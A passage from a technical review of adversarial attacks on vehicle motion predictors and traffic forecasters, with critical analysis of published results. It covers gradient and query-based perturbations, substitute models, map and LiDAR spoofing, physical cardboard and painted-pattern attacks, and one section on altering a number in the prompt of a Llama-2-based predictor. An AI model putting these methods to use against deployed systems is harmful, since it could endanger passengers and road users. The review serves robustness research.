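*EL-Attack* (Bai, Tian and colleagues, 2025) replaces hand-written limits with a network that has learned what driving looks like. An autoencoder compresses a car's motion history into a short list of numbers (its latent representation) and reconstructs a path from them. One number represents the car's timing along the road, three represent the intention to go straight, left or right, and the rest hold other information used in the reconstruction. During training, discriminators keep these numbers within chosen distributions so that the reconstructed paths resemble real ones.

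The attack adds noise to the timing and shifts the steering intention towards the self-driving car. A second objective, based on positions, rewards histories that move the predicted path towards a point in the middle of the lane ahead of the self-driving car, because the self-driving car must react to a car that seems about to enter that space.

On Argoverse, another driving dataset, Bai and colleagues report that their attack succeeded in 89.2% of 250 tests against the predictor VectorNet and 87.6% against TNT, compared with 85.2% and 72.4% for SA-Attack. Against these two predictors, 3% to 6% of their paths looked like dangerous driving, compared with 12% to 21% for SA-Attack. Their attack succeeded in 41.6% of tests against Traj-LLM, a predictor built on a large language model.

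The comparison with older attacks needs checking before anyone relies on it. For the position attack and its corrected version, the paper gives four pairs of ADE and FDE values. Three of these pairs exactly match values that Cao and colleagues had published for different predictors on nuScenes. Separate experiments are very unlikely to match on six numbers by chance.

### Altering the future as well as the past

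Schumann and colleagues perturb the controls of the past and future paths together, so that the two always connect. Each path must stay within 0.9 metres of the recorded one. For the future path, they measure the distance to the nearest point of the recorded path, so the car may be early or late but must make roughly the same turn.

The attack that maximised the ADE under these conditions produced the ADE of 0.25 metres mentioned earlier, but maximising the FDE instead raised the ADE to 0.58 metres, so the first search had missed a better solution. The figures are also small because the predictor forecasts only 1.2 seconds ahead.

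An attacker who controls the future path can also plan a collision and hide it. The attacker searches for a future path that hits the self-driving car and a past path that leaves the prediction almost unchanged. In 72% of the left turns, the altered path led to a collision, and the predictor's average error on the recorded path was no larger than usual.

This result reflects what a hostile driver can do in 1.2 seconds more than any flaw in Trajectron++, although Schumann and colleagues take it as evidence of a dangerous weakness. The past positions moved by at most 7 centimetres on average, and this version limits the controls but not how far the future path may deviate. In most cases, the attacker drives almost normally and then steers into the other car, which no predictor could foresee from the history alone.

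### What each constraint allows

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Main limits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Past positions | 1 metre, speed, acceleration and jerk | Very tight turns at low speed |
| Cao and colleagues | Past acceleration and curvature | Vehicle limits, penalty for distance | Drift, sudden steering |
| Tan and colleagues | Past positions | As for Zhang and colleagues, scaled separately | New violations between neighbouring positions |
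| Yin and colleagues | Shape of the past path | Gradual steering, fixed end points | Loss of braking and acceleration |
| Bai and colleagues | Latent representation | Resemblance to recorded driving | A different intention |
| Schumann and colleagues | Past and future controls | Limits on controls, 0.9 metres | High sideways acceleration at speed |

Hagenus (2024) developed an earlier version of the future-path method in a master's thesis, *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*. The thesis points out that the penalty in AdvDO sets no absolute limit on distance, so some altered paths may stray much further than a metre.

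### Why the error figures can't be ranked

Four of these studies tested Trajectron++ without a map on nuScenes, with the same history and forecast lengths, so their results should at least agree when there is no attack. The table gives average errors in metres.

| Study | No attack | Under attack | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 5.31 | 8.73 | 3.42 (64%) |
| Cao and colleagues | 2.10 | 3.58 | 1.48 (70%) |
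| Yin and colleagues | 3.84 | 7.31 | 3.47 (90%) |
| Tan and colleagues | 0.45 | Targeted | – |

The error without an attack varies almost twelvefold. The attack by Zhang and colleagues looks more than twice as strong as AdvDO when measured in metres, but weaker when measured in per cent. Errors without an attack differ even more for GRIP++ on Apolloscape, where Zhang and colleagues report 1.97 metres and Tan and colleagues report 0.013. An average error of 1.3 centimetres over three seconds of city driving is hard to believe. Each team trained its own models and chose its own test scenes, which may explain some of the differences.

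The method of averaging matters too. Yin and colleagues report a 120% rise in the average of their five error values. Averaging the five percentage rises instead gives 159%. The same calculations on the ten results of Zhang and colleagues give 97% and 154%, neither of which matches their published 167%. The older attack looks stronger in the published figures, but the newer one produces the larger rise when either calculation is applied to both studies.

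Comparisons within one study are safer but also need care. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a map makes Trajectron++ more robust because it lowers the error by 22% on normal histories and by 31% on altered ones, but their results table shows reductions of 49% and 22%. The attack added 4.12 metres to the error with the map and 3.42 metres without it. In the other two studies, the map reduced the added error by at most 0.16 metres. A map makes predictions more accurate, but these results give little evidence that it makes them more robust.

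### When the changed prediction is correct

All these scores measure error against the recorded path, which may no longer be the right answer after the attacker has changed the history. If an altered history leaves a car 0.5 m/s faster than in the recording, a predictor that correctly projects that speed forward will place the car 1.6 metres further along, on average, over the next six seconds. The scores count this as a 1.6-metre error, although the prediction is correct for the altered history.

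The AdvDO attack raised the prediction error by 1.3 to 1.6 metres when it could change the car's current speed and position. A predictor responding correctly to a car in a slightly different state could produce a rise of that size. When the current state was fixed, the error rose by 0.34 to 0.60 metres. This is better evidence of a real weakness, because the current heading and speed match the recording and only the earlier movements can have misled the predictor.

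The left-turn example from Schumann and colleagues, described earlier, is the extreme case, because the altered history can rule out the recorded manoeuvre. Hagenus adds that larger changes to a path make it harder to tell a fault in the predictor from a real change in behaviour. Therefore, either the attack must preserve what the driver was about to do, or the tester must score the prediction against the path the attacker goes on to drive.

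Zhang and colleagues argue that their 1-metre limit preserves the original driving behaviour. They also check that the car could rejoin its recorded future path within the limits. This shows that the car could follow that path, but not that it probably would. A car that has just drifted towards the lane marking can return to the middle of the lane, but many drivers who drift that way are about to change lanes.

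Cao and colleagues try to measure the change in behaviour by estimating how strongly a car's path influences its neighbours' plans. This influence changed by 1.12 to 1.34 under their attack and by 2.33 under the position attack. They also showed 50 altered paths to five licensed drivers, who judged that on average 2.2 of the paths broke traffic rules. These judgements don't measure the change in behaviour, because a lane change is legal and the drivers could have approved a path that no longer suggested the original manoeuvre.

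Yin and colleagues fix the end of the altered path, which keeps the position consistent with what follows but not necessarily the speed. EL-Attack instead deliberately changes the numbers that represent the driver's intention, so its success rates can't show whether the predictor responded wrongly or correctly to the altered history.

The method of Schumann and colleagues comes closest to meeting the objection, because it constrains the past and the future together. But their printed formula for the ADE compares the prediction with the recorded future rather than the altered one. These two futures can differ by up to 0.9 metres sideways and by more along the road, so part of the remaining error may still come from the choice of reference.

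Even if the objection is correct, an attack can still endanger passengers. An attacker can drive a history that usually precedes a lane change and then go straight on, as in the faked lane change by Zhang and colleagues. Expecting a lane change may have been reasonable, but the self-driving car still brakes hard unnecessarily. Whether the predictor was at fault doesn't affect the passengers' safety, but it matters to an engineer, because retraining would not help if the same history really does lead to a lane change most of the time.

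A tester could tell the two cases apart by searching a large dataset for real histories similar to the altered one and checking what those drivers did next. If most of them changed lanes, the prediction was sound, and the planner has to handle the exceptions. None of these studies reports such a test.

Trajectron++ predicts several paths with a probability for each, which gives the planner some of the information it would need. Three of the studies score only the most probable path. If an attack moves the probability of a lane change from 45% to 55%, that score can change by metres, even though a planner that considers both paths would hardly need to change its plan.

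## Attacks without access to the model's gradients

Most of the attacks described so far follow the gradient of the model's error, which requires a copy of the model. An attacker without one can train an imitation, estimate the gradient from the model's outputs, or try many inputs and keep the ones that work. The usual measure of effort is the number of queries, meaning inputs that the attacker submits to the model to see its output. The methods below need from zero to about 60,000 queries for one input.

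### Training a substitute on the model's answers

Poudel and Li (2021), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Network-wide Multi-step Traffic State Prediction Models*, attack forecasters of hourly traffic flow at 150 sensors in Los Angeles. Their attacker knows nothing about the model's design, training data or settings, but can submit any input and see the full forecast. The attack has three steps:

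1. The attacker submits 9,157 twelve-hour windows of real traffic data and records the twelve-hour forecast for each.
2. The attacker trains a substitute on these pairs, so that it learns to reproduce the target's forecasts, mistakes included.
3. The attacker computes perturbations on the substitute, using FGSM or its iterative version, and feeds the altered inputs to the target.

The substitute is a modified ResNet-50, a 50-layer network designed for images, and it has no road graph. Two of the targets do use graphs: DCRNN, the diffusion forecaster described at the start, and GCGRNN, which learns its own links between sensors. Poudel and Li also attacked linear regression and a historical average, with a separate substitute for each target. The table gives the root mean square error in vehicles per hour.

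| Forecaster | No attack | FGSM | Iterative FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCGRNN | 530 | 670 (+26%) | 607 (+15%) |
| DCRNN | 770 | 1,186 (+54%) | 1,014 (+32%) |
| Linear regression | 1,870 | 1,917 (+2%) | 1,891 (+1%) |
| Historical average | 935 | 935 | 935 |

The attacker falsifies the readings of all 150 sensors, changing each by at most 0.2 standard deviations. The lowest count in the data is 1.89 standard deviations below the mean, so if that count is close to zero, the largest allowed change is about a tenth of the average flow.

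Iterative FGSM did less damage than single-step FGSM, although it is usually the stronger attack when the attacker has access to the model. One reason is that it changed the inputs less. The extra steps may also tailor the perturbation to quirks of the substitute model that the target doesn't share, which would be consistent with what Jia and colleagues found with travel-mode classifiers.

### Is linear regression really robust?

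Poudel and Li conclude that traditional models can be more robust than deep learning models. The historical average is necessarily more robust because it ignores current readings. During the attacks, it would have given better forecasts than DCRNN but worse ones than GCGRNN.

The case for linear regression is much weaker. Poudel and Li also report how far the attack moved each model's forecasts, apparently as squared changes added up over the 150 × 12 = 1,800 numbers in a forecast. For linear regression under FGSM, the typical change per number is

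$$\sqrt{\frac{3.16 \times 10^8}{1800}} \approx 419 \text{ vehicles per hour}$$

The same calculation gives 426 for GCGRNN and 986 for DCRNN, with input changes of about 431 in all three cases. The attack therefore moved linear regression's forecasts by almost the same amount as GCGRNN's.

Its error barely rose in percentage terms because it was already so large, at 1,870 vehicles. If a change is unrelated to the original error, their squares add, giving $\sqrt{1870^2 + 419^2} \approx 1{,}916$, almost exactly the measured 1,917. DCRNN's forecasts, by contrast, moved more than twice as far as its inputs, so its sensitivity is real.

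### Transfer without any queries

An attacker may not need the target model's outputs. Zhang assumes that operators keep their forecasters secret and that the attacker trains a surrogate on public traffic data. Using the corridor attacks described earlier, Zhang tested every pairing of surrogate and target among five forecasters on three datasets. In the 60 of 75 combinations where the surrogate and target had different architectures, the perturbation always raised the corridor error, though by less than an attack computed on the target itself.

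The percentage rises in error were largest for DCRNN and on PeMS-D4, though the very low starting errors on PeMS-D4 inflate any percentage, as in the white-box results. Attackers who saw only part of the network did about as well as those who saw all of it, once they had reconstructed the missing readings. However, the surrogate and target models used data from the same benchmark in each test. Attacks could transfer less well to a real operator's model if the operator has different sensors, a longer history or private data.

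Transfer between motion predictors is less consistent. Zhang and colleagues computed white-box perturbations for one predictor on Apolloscape and applied them to another predictor. About 90% of the transferred paths raised the second predictor's error. For each pair, the table shows the target's error as a percentage of the source's error under the same perturbation, averaged over six measures.

| Target | Perturbation from FQA | Perturbation from GRIP++ | Perturbation from Trajectron++ |
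|---|---|---|---|
| FQA | – | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| GRIP++ | 42.8% | – | 39.5% |
| Trajectron++ | 16.5% | 15.5% | – |

These scores include the error that the target makes without any attack. Judging by the average errors in the same study, a perturbation with no effect on the target would score roughly 8% when moved from FQA to Trajectron++ and 11% when moved from Trajectron++ to FQA. Perturbations therefore transfer well to FQA but poorly to Trajectron++. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Trajectron++ uses more features of the path, which a perturbation computed on a simpler predictor doesn't fully exploit.

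An attacker can also use surrogates to corrupt training data. Zhang cites a 2025 study by Xin Wang, Feilong Wang and colleagues, *Transferability in Data Poisoning Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, as evidence that such poisoning works across architectures. According to *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning attacks, a surrogate works better when it is about as complex as the target, and attackers can improve transfer by computing the poison on several models at once.

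### Measuring a slope with two queries

Zhu and colleagues estimate the gradient of the target itself. They call their method a diffusion attack because its effect spreads through the graph. The attacker tries to maximise $\Phi$, the total fall in predicted speed across the network. Since $\Phi$ depends only on the forecasts with and without the perturbation, the attacker doesn't need to know the future traffic.

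The estimate comes from simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA. At each step the attacker draws a random direction $\Delta$, a list in which every entry is +1 or −1, and queries the model on either side of the current perturbation $U$:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\Phi(U + c\Delta) - \Phi(U - c\Delta)}{2c}\,\Delta$$

Here $c$ is a small distance. The fraction is the slope of $\Phi$ in the direction $\Delta$, and multiplying it by $\Delta$ gives a rough estimate of the whole gradient.

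The linear predictor from the FGSM example shows how this works. Its weights are 0.9, −0.3 and 0.4, but the attacker doesn't know them. With readings of 60, 62 and 55 km/h, the forecast is 57.4 km/h. The attacker draws the direction (+1, +1, −1) and sets $c$ to 1 km/h. The first query, with readings of 61, 63 and 54, returns 57.6 km/h. The second, with 59, 61 and 56, returns 57.2 km/h. The slope of the forecast along this direction is (57.6 − 57.2) / 2 = 0.2, which equals 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.4.

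The resulting gradient estimate is (0.2, 0.2, −0.2), which has the wrong sign for two of the three readings. A small step against it still lowers the forecast, only more slowly than a step against the true gradient. Over many random directions, the mistakes cancel out:

| Direction | Slope | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1, +1) | 1.0 | (1.0, 1.0, 1.0) |
| (+1, +1, −1) | 0.2 | (0.2, 0.2, −0.2) |
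| (+1, −1, +1) | 1.6 | (1.6, −1.6, 1.6) |
| (+1, −1, −1) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.8, −0.8) |
| Average | | (0.9, −0.3, 0.4) |

The four opposite directions give the same estimates, so the average over all eight is exactly the true gradient.

Measuring the effect of each reading separately would take two queries per reading, or 4,968 for an hour of METR-LA data. SPSA takes two queries per step however long the input is, but it needs many steps because each estimate is noisy. Zhu and colleagues run 30,000 steps, or 60,000 queries, for one input. An attacker would have to make 200 queries a second to finish before the next readings arrive five minutes later.

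### Spending a budget of links

The attacker must also choose which sensors to falsify, and those sensors can have no more than 50 links in total, the limit mentioned earlier. The attacker first runs 100 SPSA steps with every sensor open to change and records how far each sensor's forecast falls. The attacker then greedily selects the sensors with the largest fall per link until the limit is reached. The saliency ranking of Liu and colleagues also selects sensors to attack, but it needs the model's gradients.

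Suppose the forecast falls by 12 km/h at sensor A, which has six links, by 5 km/h at B, which has one, and by 9 km/h at C, which has three. With a budget of six links, the greedy rule selects B and C, whose falls total 14 km/h, and leaves two links unused. Selecting A alone would use the whole budget for a fall of 12 km/h.

This score measures how easily a sensor's own forecast moves when every reading is false, but a network-wide attack needs a measure of how much that sensor's false readings harm its neighbours. The attack also uses a sensor's number of links to represent how hard it is to tamper with, which is questionable because having more neighbours doesn't make a detector harder to tamper with. Zhu and colleagues describe the attack as independent of the road graph, but the attacker would have to get these link counts from the graph.

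The next table gives the average change in the forecasts, in km/h, for three forecasters that look five minutes ahead.

| Choice of sensors | Los Angeles: ST-GCN / T-GCN / A3T-GCN | Hong Kong: ST-GCN / T-GCN / A3T-GCN |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.1 / 1.3 / 1.9 | 14.6 / 8.7 / 20.4 |
| Highest PageRank per link | 4.7 / 3.7 / 5.1 | 22.6 / 13.0 / 34.5 |
| Largest fall, ignoring cost | 3.2 / 1.5 / 7.7 | 18.6 / 7.4 / 29.0 |
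| Largest fall per link | 5.5 / 4.4 / 12.7 | 23.3 / 12.2 / 32.9 |

In Los Angeles, the full method does best on all three models, and accounting for cost matters a great deal. In Hong Kong, PageRank does about as well without the 100 trial steps. The changes there are very large compared with the average speed of 45 km/h, but the attacker may lower a victim's readings to zero.

Forecasts for Hong Kong may be more vulnerable than those for Los Angeles because the same attack budget covers more of the network. This explanation is simpler than the one Zhu and colleagues suggest, which is that Hong Kong's traffic changes so much during the day. Hong Kong's 179 roads have an average of two links each, so a budget of 50 covers about 14% of the network. The 207 sensors in Los Angeles average 14 links each, so the same budget covers less than 2%. Even attacking randomly chosen roads in Hong Kong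 does more damage than the full method does in Los Angeles, as one would expect if the attacker controls far more of the network. A fair comparison would give the attacker the same share of each network.

### Searching with a swarm

One car's history on Apolloscape contains only twelve coordinates, few enough for an attacker to search without any gradient. Zhang and colleagues, whose white-box attack the previous section described, also tried particle swarm optimisation. The swarm consists of ten candidate perturbations, called particles. In the standard method, each particle $x$ moves with a velocity $v$ that the attacker updates after every round:

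$$v \leftarrow w\,v + c_1 r_1 (b - x) + c_2 r_2 (g - x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + v$$

Here $b$ is the particle's best position so far, $g$ is the best position so far among all particles, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues set $w$ to 1 and the other two coefficients to 0.5 and 0.3.

In an example with a single coordinate and both random numbers equal to 1, a particle currently shifts the car by 0.2 metres and last moved by 0.1 metres. Its own best shift was 0.3 metres and the swarm's best is 0.6 metres. The new velocity is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.27, so the next candidate shift is 0.47 metres.

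The attacker scores each candidate by the prediction error it causes and enforces the same physical limits as in the white-box attack. The search uses ten particles and lasts at most 100 rounds, or about 1,000 queries. On Apolloscape, its results were very similar to the white-box attack's on all six measures of error, but its perturbations were larger overall. Zhang and colleagues attribute the similar results to the small, tightly limited search space. The result probably wouldn't carry over to a traffic table with thousands of numbers, where ten particles could explore very little of the space.

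### Using only a yes or a no

The swarm compares candidates by how much error they cause. *DTP-Attack* describes a search that uses only whether a candidate succeeds. An attack on the predicted intention succeeds if it shifts the predicted path by an average of more than 2 metres sideways or 3 metres lengthwise, which could make a car that is going straight seem about to turn. The search starts with a large perturbation that succeeds and shrinks it:

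1. The attacker takes a random sideways step, at right angles to the line back to the original path. If the new candidate fails, the attacker shortens the step by 5% and tries again.
2. The attacker takes a step towards the original path, and shortens it by 10% whenever the candidate fails.
3. The attacker repeats both steps until the forward step becomes negligible or the limit of 1,000 rounds runs out.

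The sideways steps matter because moving straight back to the original soon reaches a point where the attack stops working. Suppose the attacker moves one recorded position $a$ metres forward and $b$ metres sideways, and the attack succeeds whenever $0.6a + 0.8b$ is at least 0.3. Starting from $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0$, the attacker can only shrink the shift to 0.5 metres by moving straight back. Increasing $b$ by 0.1 metres then raises the sum to 0.38, so the attacker can move back towards the original again, to $a = 0.395$ and $b = 0.079$, a shift of about 0.40 metres. Repeating these two steps brings the shift closer to 0.3 metres, the smallest that succeeds.

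*DTP-Attack* reports results for 100 scenes from each dataset. An altered path counted as a success only if it also stayed within the vehicle limits from Yin and colleagues' study. The ADE columns are in metres.

| Predictor and dataset | Success at changing intention | ADE without attack | ADE under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++, nuScenes | 81% | 4.34 | 8.27 |
| GRIP++, Apolloscape | 76% | 1.66 | 4.68 |
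| Trajectron++, nuScenes | 78% | 3.84 | 8.15 |
| Trajectron++, Apolloscape | 80% | 1.00 | 4.23 |
| Trajectron++ with map, nuScenes | 41% | 1.99 | 4.05 |

The success rates range from 41% to 81%, and the ADE rises to between 1.9 and 4.2 times its original value. These multiples are a poor measure of how much damage the attack could do, because the search is designed to keep the error just above a chosen threshold, which was an ADE of 7.5 metres on nuScenes and 3.5 metres on Apolloscape. The 4.2-fold increase occurred in the predictor with the lowest starting error. A higher threshold would give larger multiples wherever the attack still succeeded.

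According to the paper's abstract, the perturbations used in the intention attacks are smaller than 0.45 metres, but the results list sizes only for the attacks that raise the error. Those sizes range from 0.12 to 0.45 and are labelled as mean squared errors, although their unit is metres. If they are mean squared errors, their square roots give typical shifts of 0.35 to 0.67 metres.

The map halved the success rate, and the error-raising attack on the predictor that used it needed the largest perturbation of all. This is better evidence that maps help than the white-box studies provided.

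*DTP-Attack* also reports better results than particle swarm search when each method may use 1,000 queries per scene. But its worked example uses 2,007 queries, and each round of the algorithm needs at least two, so the limit may apply to rounds rather than queries. Any extra queries would have a limited effect, because most of the reduction in perturbation size comes within the first 300. The comparison also limited the swarm to bounds set by DTP-Attack.

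### Changing one number in a prompt

In *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats*, Wang and Liu (2025) attack a motion predictor built on the large language model Llama-2-13B. The model reads a written description of the scene, including the speeds and distances of nearby vehicles, and predicts the self-driving car's path over the next four seconds and whether it will change lanes. Because the speeds are written as text, an attacker can't use gradients to perturb them as easily as they could with coordinates.

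The attacker changes one number describing one nearby vehicle by at most 10%. To find it, Wang and Liu use differential evolution, which keeps a small population of candidates and builds new ones from the differences between old ones:

$$v = x_{1} + 0.5\,(x_{2} - x_{3})$$

If three candidates change a speed by +2%, +6% and −4%, the new candidate changes it by 2 + 0.5 × (6 + 4) = 7%. The new candidate replaces an old one if it causes a larger error. Each candidate also contains the index of the number to change, which the formula combines in the same way. Arithmetic on positions in a list has no clear meaning, so this part of the search is probably close to random.

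On 1,000 scenes from highD, a dataset of German motorway traffic, the attack raised the error in the predicted position after four seconds by 29%, from 0.70 to 0.90 metres. The F1 score for lane changes, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect model, fell from 92 to 81. The share of cases in which the model recognised that the car was staying in its lane fell from 100% to 76%, so it often predicted a lane change that did not happen.

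Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, which Wang and Liu take as proof that the search finds real weaknesses. But they compare a single random change with the best of the roughly 55 changes the search may try with five candidates and ten rounds. The most damaging of 55 random changes would have been a fairer baseline.

A smaller model with 7 billion parameters was less accurate before the attack, but its accuracy fell less. Its position error hardly changed, at 0.89 metres, and its F1 score fell from 87 to 80. The larger model's advantage disappeared under attack. A version of the larger model that first listed the relevant features of the scene kept an F1 score of 88.

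### Would a deployed predictor answer an outsider?

| Attack | What the attacker must see | Queries | Other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poudel and Li | Complete forecasts | 9,157 to train the substitute, then none | Control of all 150 sensors |
| Zhang, with a surrogate | Nothing from the target | None | Public data similar to the operator's |
| Zhu and colleagues | Complete forecasts | About 60,200 per input | The same traffic for every query |
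| Zhang and colleagues, swarm | Predicted path | About 1,000 per scene | The attacker's own future path |
| *DTP-Attack* | Success or failure | 1,000 per scene, 2,007 in the example | The attacker's own future path |
| Wang and Liu | Predicted path and intention | About 55 per scene | The victim's future path |

The query counts for the swarm, SPSA and differential evolution follow from the published settings. In every case, the researchers queried a model they ran themselves.

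Zhu and colleagues assume that an attacker can see both readings and forecasts, because both describe public traffic conditions. Published forecasts show only what the model predicts from the readings it actually received, but that is enough to imitate the model. If a system updates every five minutes and its operator publishes numerical forecasts for each sensor, not just colours on a map, an observer could collect 9,157 pairs of readings and forecasts in 32 days. With hourly data like Poudel and Li's, it would take more than a year.

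SPSA requires the model's forecasts for inputs that the attacker makes up. To get them from a live system, the attacker would have to send false readings, wait for the forecast, and then send different false readings while the real traffic stayed the same. In the example above, the two forecasts differed by 0.4 km/h, which any ordinary change in traffic would hide. Even if traffic conditions never changed, 60,000 forecasts at five-minute intervals would take 208 days.

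A self-driving car doesn't need to send its predictions to anyone. Wang and Liu suggest that an attacker could query a cloud service or another vehicle that uses the same model. But owning a car with the model doesn't reveal the predicted paths unless the attacker gets into its software, and an attacker who does that may be able to copy the model and use its gradients.

An attacker outside the car can see only how it behaves, for instance whether it brakes. *DTP-Attack* also uses a yes-or-no result, but calculates it from the complete predicted path, which the attacker cannot see. Braking also depends on the planner and the rest of the traffic, and the attacker would have to drive past the car again for each observation.

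The swarm attack and *DTP-Attack* compare the predicted path with the car's actual future path, which the attacker controls because the car is the attacker's own. Wang and Liu's attacker also needs to know where the victim will go, but would have to guess.

Developers can query their own systems as often as they like, so they face none of these obstacles. Zhang and colleagues introduced the swarm search partly because some predictors contain steps without usable gradients, and testers can use it to attack those predictors too. For an outsider, training a surrogate on public traffic data is far more realistic than sending thousands of queries to a live system.

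## From altered data to the physical world

In nearly all the attacks described so far, researchers edited numbers in a file and passed them to a model, which shows that altered data can mislead the model. It takes separate evidence to show that someone could cause the alteration from outside, through a sensor, phone or map or by driving a car, and that the model's error would then change a route, a traffic signal or a vehicle's movement.

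In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) review 121 papers on vehicle sensor attacks and defences. They warn that an attack on one component can succeed without causing harm, because the error has to persist through detection, tracking, prediction and planning. They therefore ask how precisely an attacker controls the error, how many consecutive frames it lasts, and how close to the victim it takes effect.

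### Altered maps

In *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks* (2023), Zheng, Ying and colleagues changed the map that a motion predictor uses but left every vehicle's history unaltered. Trajectron++ and AgentFormer receive the map as a 100 × 100 pixel image in which ones and zeros mark features such as the drivable area. PGP and LaPred receive lane centre lines as lists of points. The table gives the ADE on nuScenes in metres.

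| Predictor | Original map | Small changes throughout | A few pixels flipped | Search without gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 2.37 | 4.43 | 3.45 | 2.71 |
| AgentFormer | 1.45 | 2.59 | 2.31 | 1.70 |
| PGP | 0.94 | 1.61 | – | 1.26 |
| LaPred | 1.22 | 1.73 | – | 1.41 |

Each predictor outputs ten paths and is scored only on the best one, so even a planner that considered all ten would lack a good prediction.

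The small changes alter each pixel value by at most 0.03. Rounding would erase them in a map stored as ones and zeros, so Zheng and colleagues also flipped up to 50 whole pixels, which raised the error by 46% for Trajectron++ and 59% for AgentFormer.

They assume that the attacker can edit maps on the server from which cars download them, but don't show how. They also computed each altered map for one road user at one moment, using the path that road user later took. A real attacker wouldn't know in advance who will drive past, so one altered map would have to work for many vehicles. That would probably weaken the attack, just as sharing one perturbation between several predictions weakened attacks that altered driving paths.

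### False positions for the car itself

A LiDAR scanner measures distances with a rotating laser. If the scanner turns 20 times a second, a car travelling at 30 m/s moves 1.5 metres during each rotation. Software corrects for this movement using the car's estimated position when each part of the scan was measured. In *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2021) falsified these positions, which distorted the corrected scan.

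The attack limited false shifts to 10 centimetres and false rotations to 0.01. For nearby, clearly visible cars, one detector's average precision (a score that falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones) dropped from 47.4 to 11.7 with shifts alone and to 0.2 with shifts and rotations. Random errors in position and rotation lowered it to 5.7, so most of the damage didn't depend on optimisation, though some of the random errors were larger than the attack allowed.

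Nobody spoofed a GPS signal in these experiments. Li, Wen and colleagues consider spoofing a feasible way to produce the false positions, but they expect a car to filter out shifts of a metre or more by comparing GPS with its other sensors. Zhang and colleagues write in the survey that GPS spoofing is often accurate only to about a metre, so an attacker would need much finer control than spoofing usually allows.

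The false shift also has to change during a single rotation, because the correction depends on how far the car moved and a constant offset would cancel out. The researchers assumed that a rotation takes half a second because their dataset has labels only twice a second, but the real scanner takes a twentieth of a second. An error that grows by 10 centimetres in that time adds 2 m/s to the car's apparent speed, which could conflict with its motion sensor readings.

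### Cardboard beside a parked car

The best physical evidence comes from Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*. They placed two pieces of cardboard near a parked car. Laser reflections from the cardboard shifted the box that the detector drew around the car, so the motion predictor forecast that the car was pulling out.

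The researchers first used PGD to find a false position and heading that would send the predicted path towards the victim, then looked for a placement of the objects that produced roughly this false reading. They averaged over several approach speeds so that the attack wouldn't depend on a single speed.

In tests on 100 nuScenes scenes with simulated objects, the parked car's predicted path under attack crossed the self-driving car's originally planned path in up to 63% of cases. This is the attack's "collision rate", although no vehicles collided, even in simulation. The danger is that the self-driving car may brake or swerve unnecessarily to avoid the predicted collision.

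Lou and colleagues then drove a test car past real cardboard at 5 and 10 km/h. They counted a run as a success if the planned path changed by more than a metre on average.

| Condition | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Computed placement, both sides of the road and both speeds | 18 of 20 |
| Best placement from a brute-force search | 6 of 10 |
| Random placement | 0 of 10 |
| Computed placement, cardboard moved by 0.1 m | 3 of 5 |
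| Computed placement, cardboard moved by 0.3 m | 1 of 5 |
| Computed placement, test car 1 m further left or right | 5 of 10 |

Random placement failed, which shows that the objects' position matters. Ten runs are too few to establish that the computed placement beats the brute-force search.

These trials show that ordinary objects can create the false input through a real scanner. The researchers recorded the data during the drive and fed it to the driving software for evaluation, so the trials don't show a self-driving car reacting to it. The speeds were also very low. At 10 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² stops in about 65 centimetres, so the trials provide little evidence about hard braking in normal traffic. The attacker knew all the models and had used the same test car to record the scene beforehand.

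### Making the error last

The cardboard attack targets one point on the road, and Lou and colleagues note that its effect fades once the victim has passed that point. In *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Yu, Han and colleagues tried to extend that effect. They compute a false reading for each of five successive moments, then use particle swarm optimization to find one placement of objects that comes close to producing all five.

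On 50 nuScenes scenes, the predicted and planned paths crossed in 64% of cases, compared with 42% for the single-point attack. The rates averaged over four successive time steps were 53% and 26%. But all four steps lead up to the chosen point, so the test doesn't cover the fading that Lou and colleagues describe after that point.

The size of the improvement is uncertain too. The rate was 50%, 64%, 44% and 68% with 5, 10, 15 and 20 particles in the swarm, and the 44% result is only one scene better than the single-point attack. The evidence for tolerance to position errors is stronger. When the victim was up to a metre from the expected point, the average distance between the two paths rose from 6.4 to at most 7.5 metres. For the single-point attack, an offset of 0.1 metres raised it from 7.2 to 10.3 metres, more than the 8.9 metres without an attack. Yu and colleagues report no road test.

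Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, use a painted pattern on a vehicle to mislead a passing car's cameras. The pattern is fixed, but the angle from which the cameras view it changes as the car passes. They optimise the pattern so that the detected box moves a little further in the same direction in each of three frames, as if the vehicle were cutting in. On 220 nuScenes scenarios, up to 87.5% of attacks led to hard braking in the planner's output.

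Ju and colleagues rendered the pattern into recorded camera images, so these results don't include real paint. For two common types of scenario, they tested each pattern on scenes they hadn't used to design it. For the others, they designed and tested the pattern on the same scene, which shows what a tailored pattern could achieve but not whether it would work on other scenes.

In all three of these attacks, as with some altered driving paths, the prediction may be reasonable for the input. For example, a parked car does seem to be pulling out if its box moves towards the road for several frames, and the fault then lies mainly in the detector.

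### False traffic jams and misled signals

In 2020, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert made Google Maps display a false traffic jam by pulling a handcart with 99 phones along city streets. The phones were actually moving at walking pace, so their reports agreed with one another without any optimisation. Like the attacker in the crowd-flow grid attack, he could add devices but not remove other people's.

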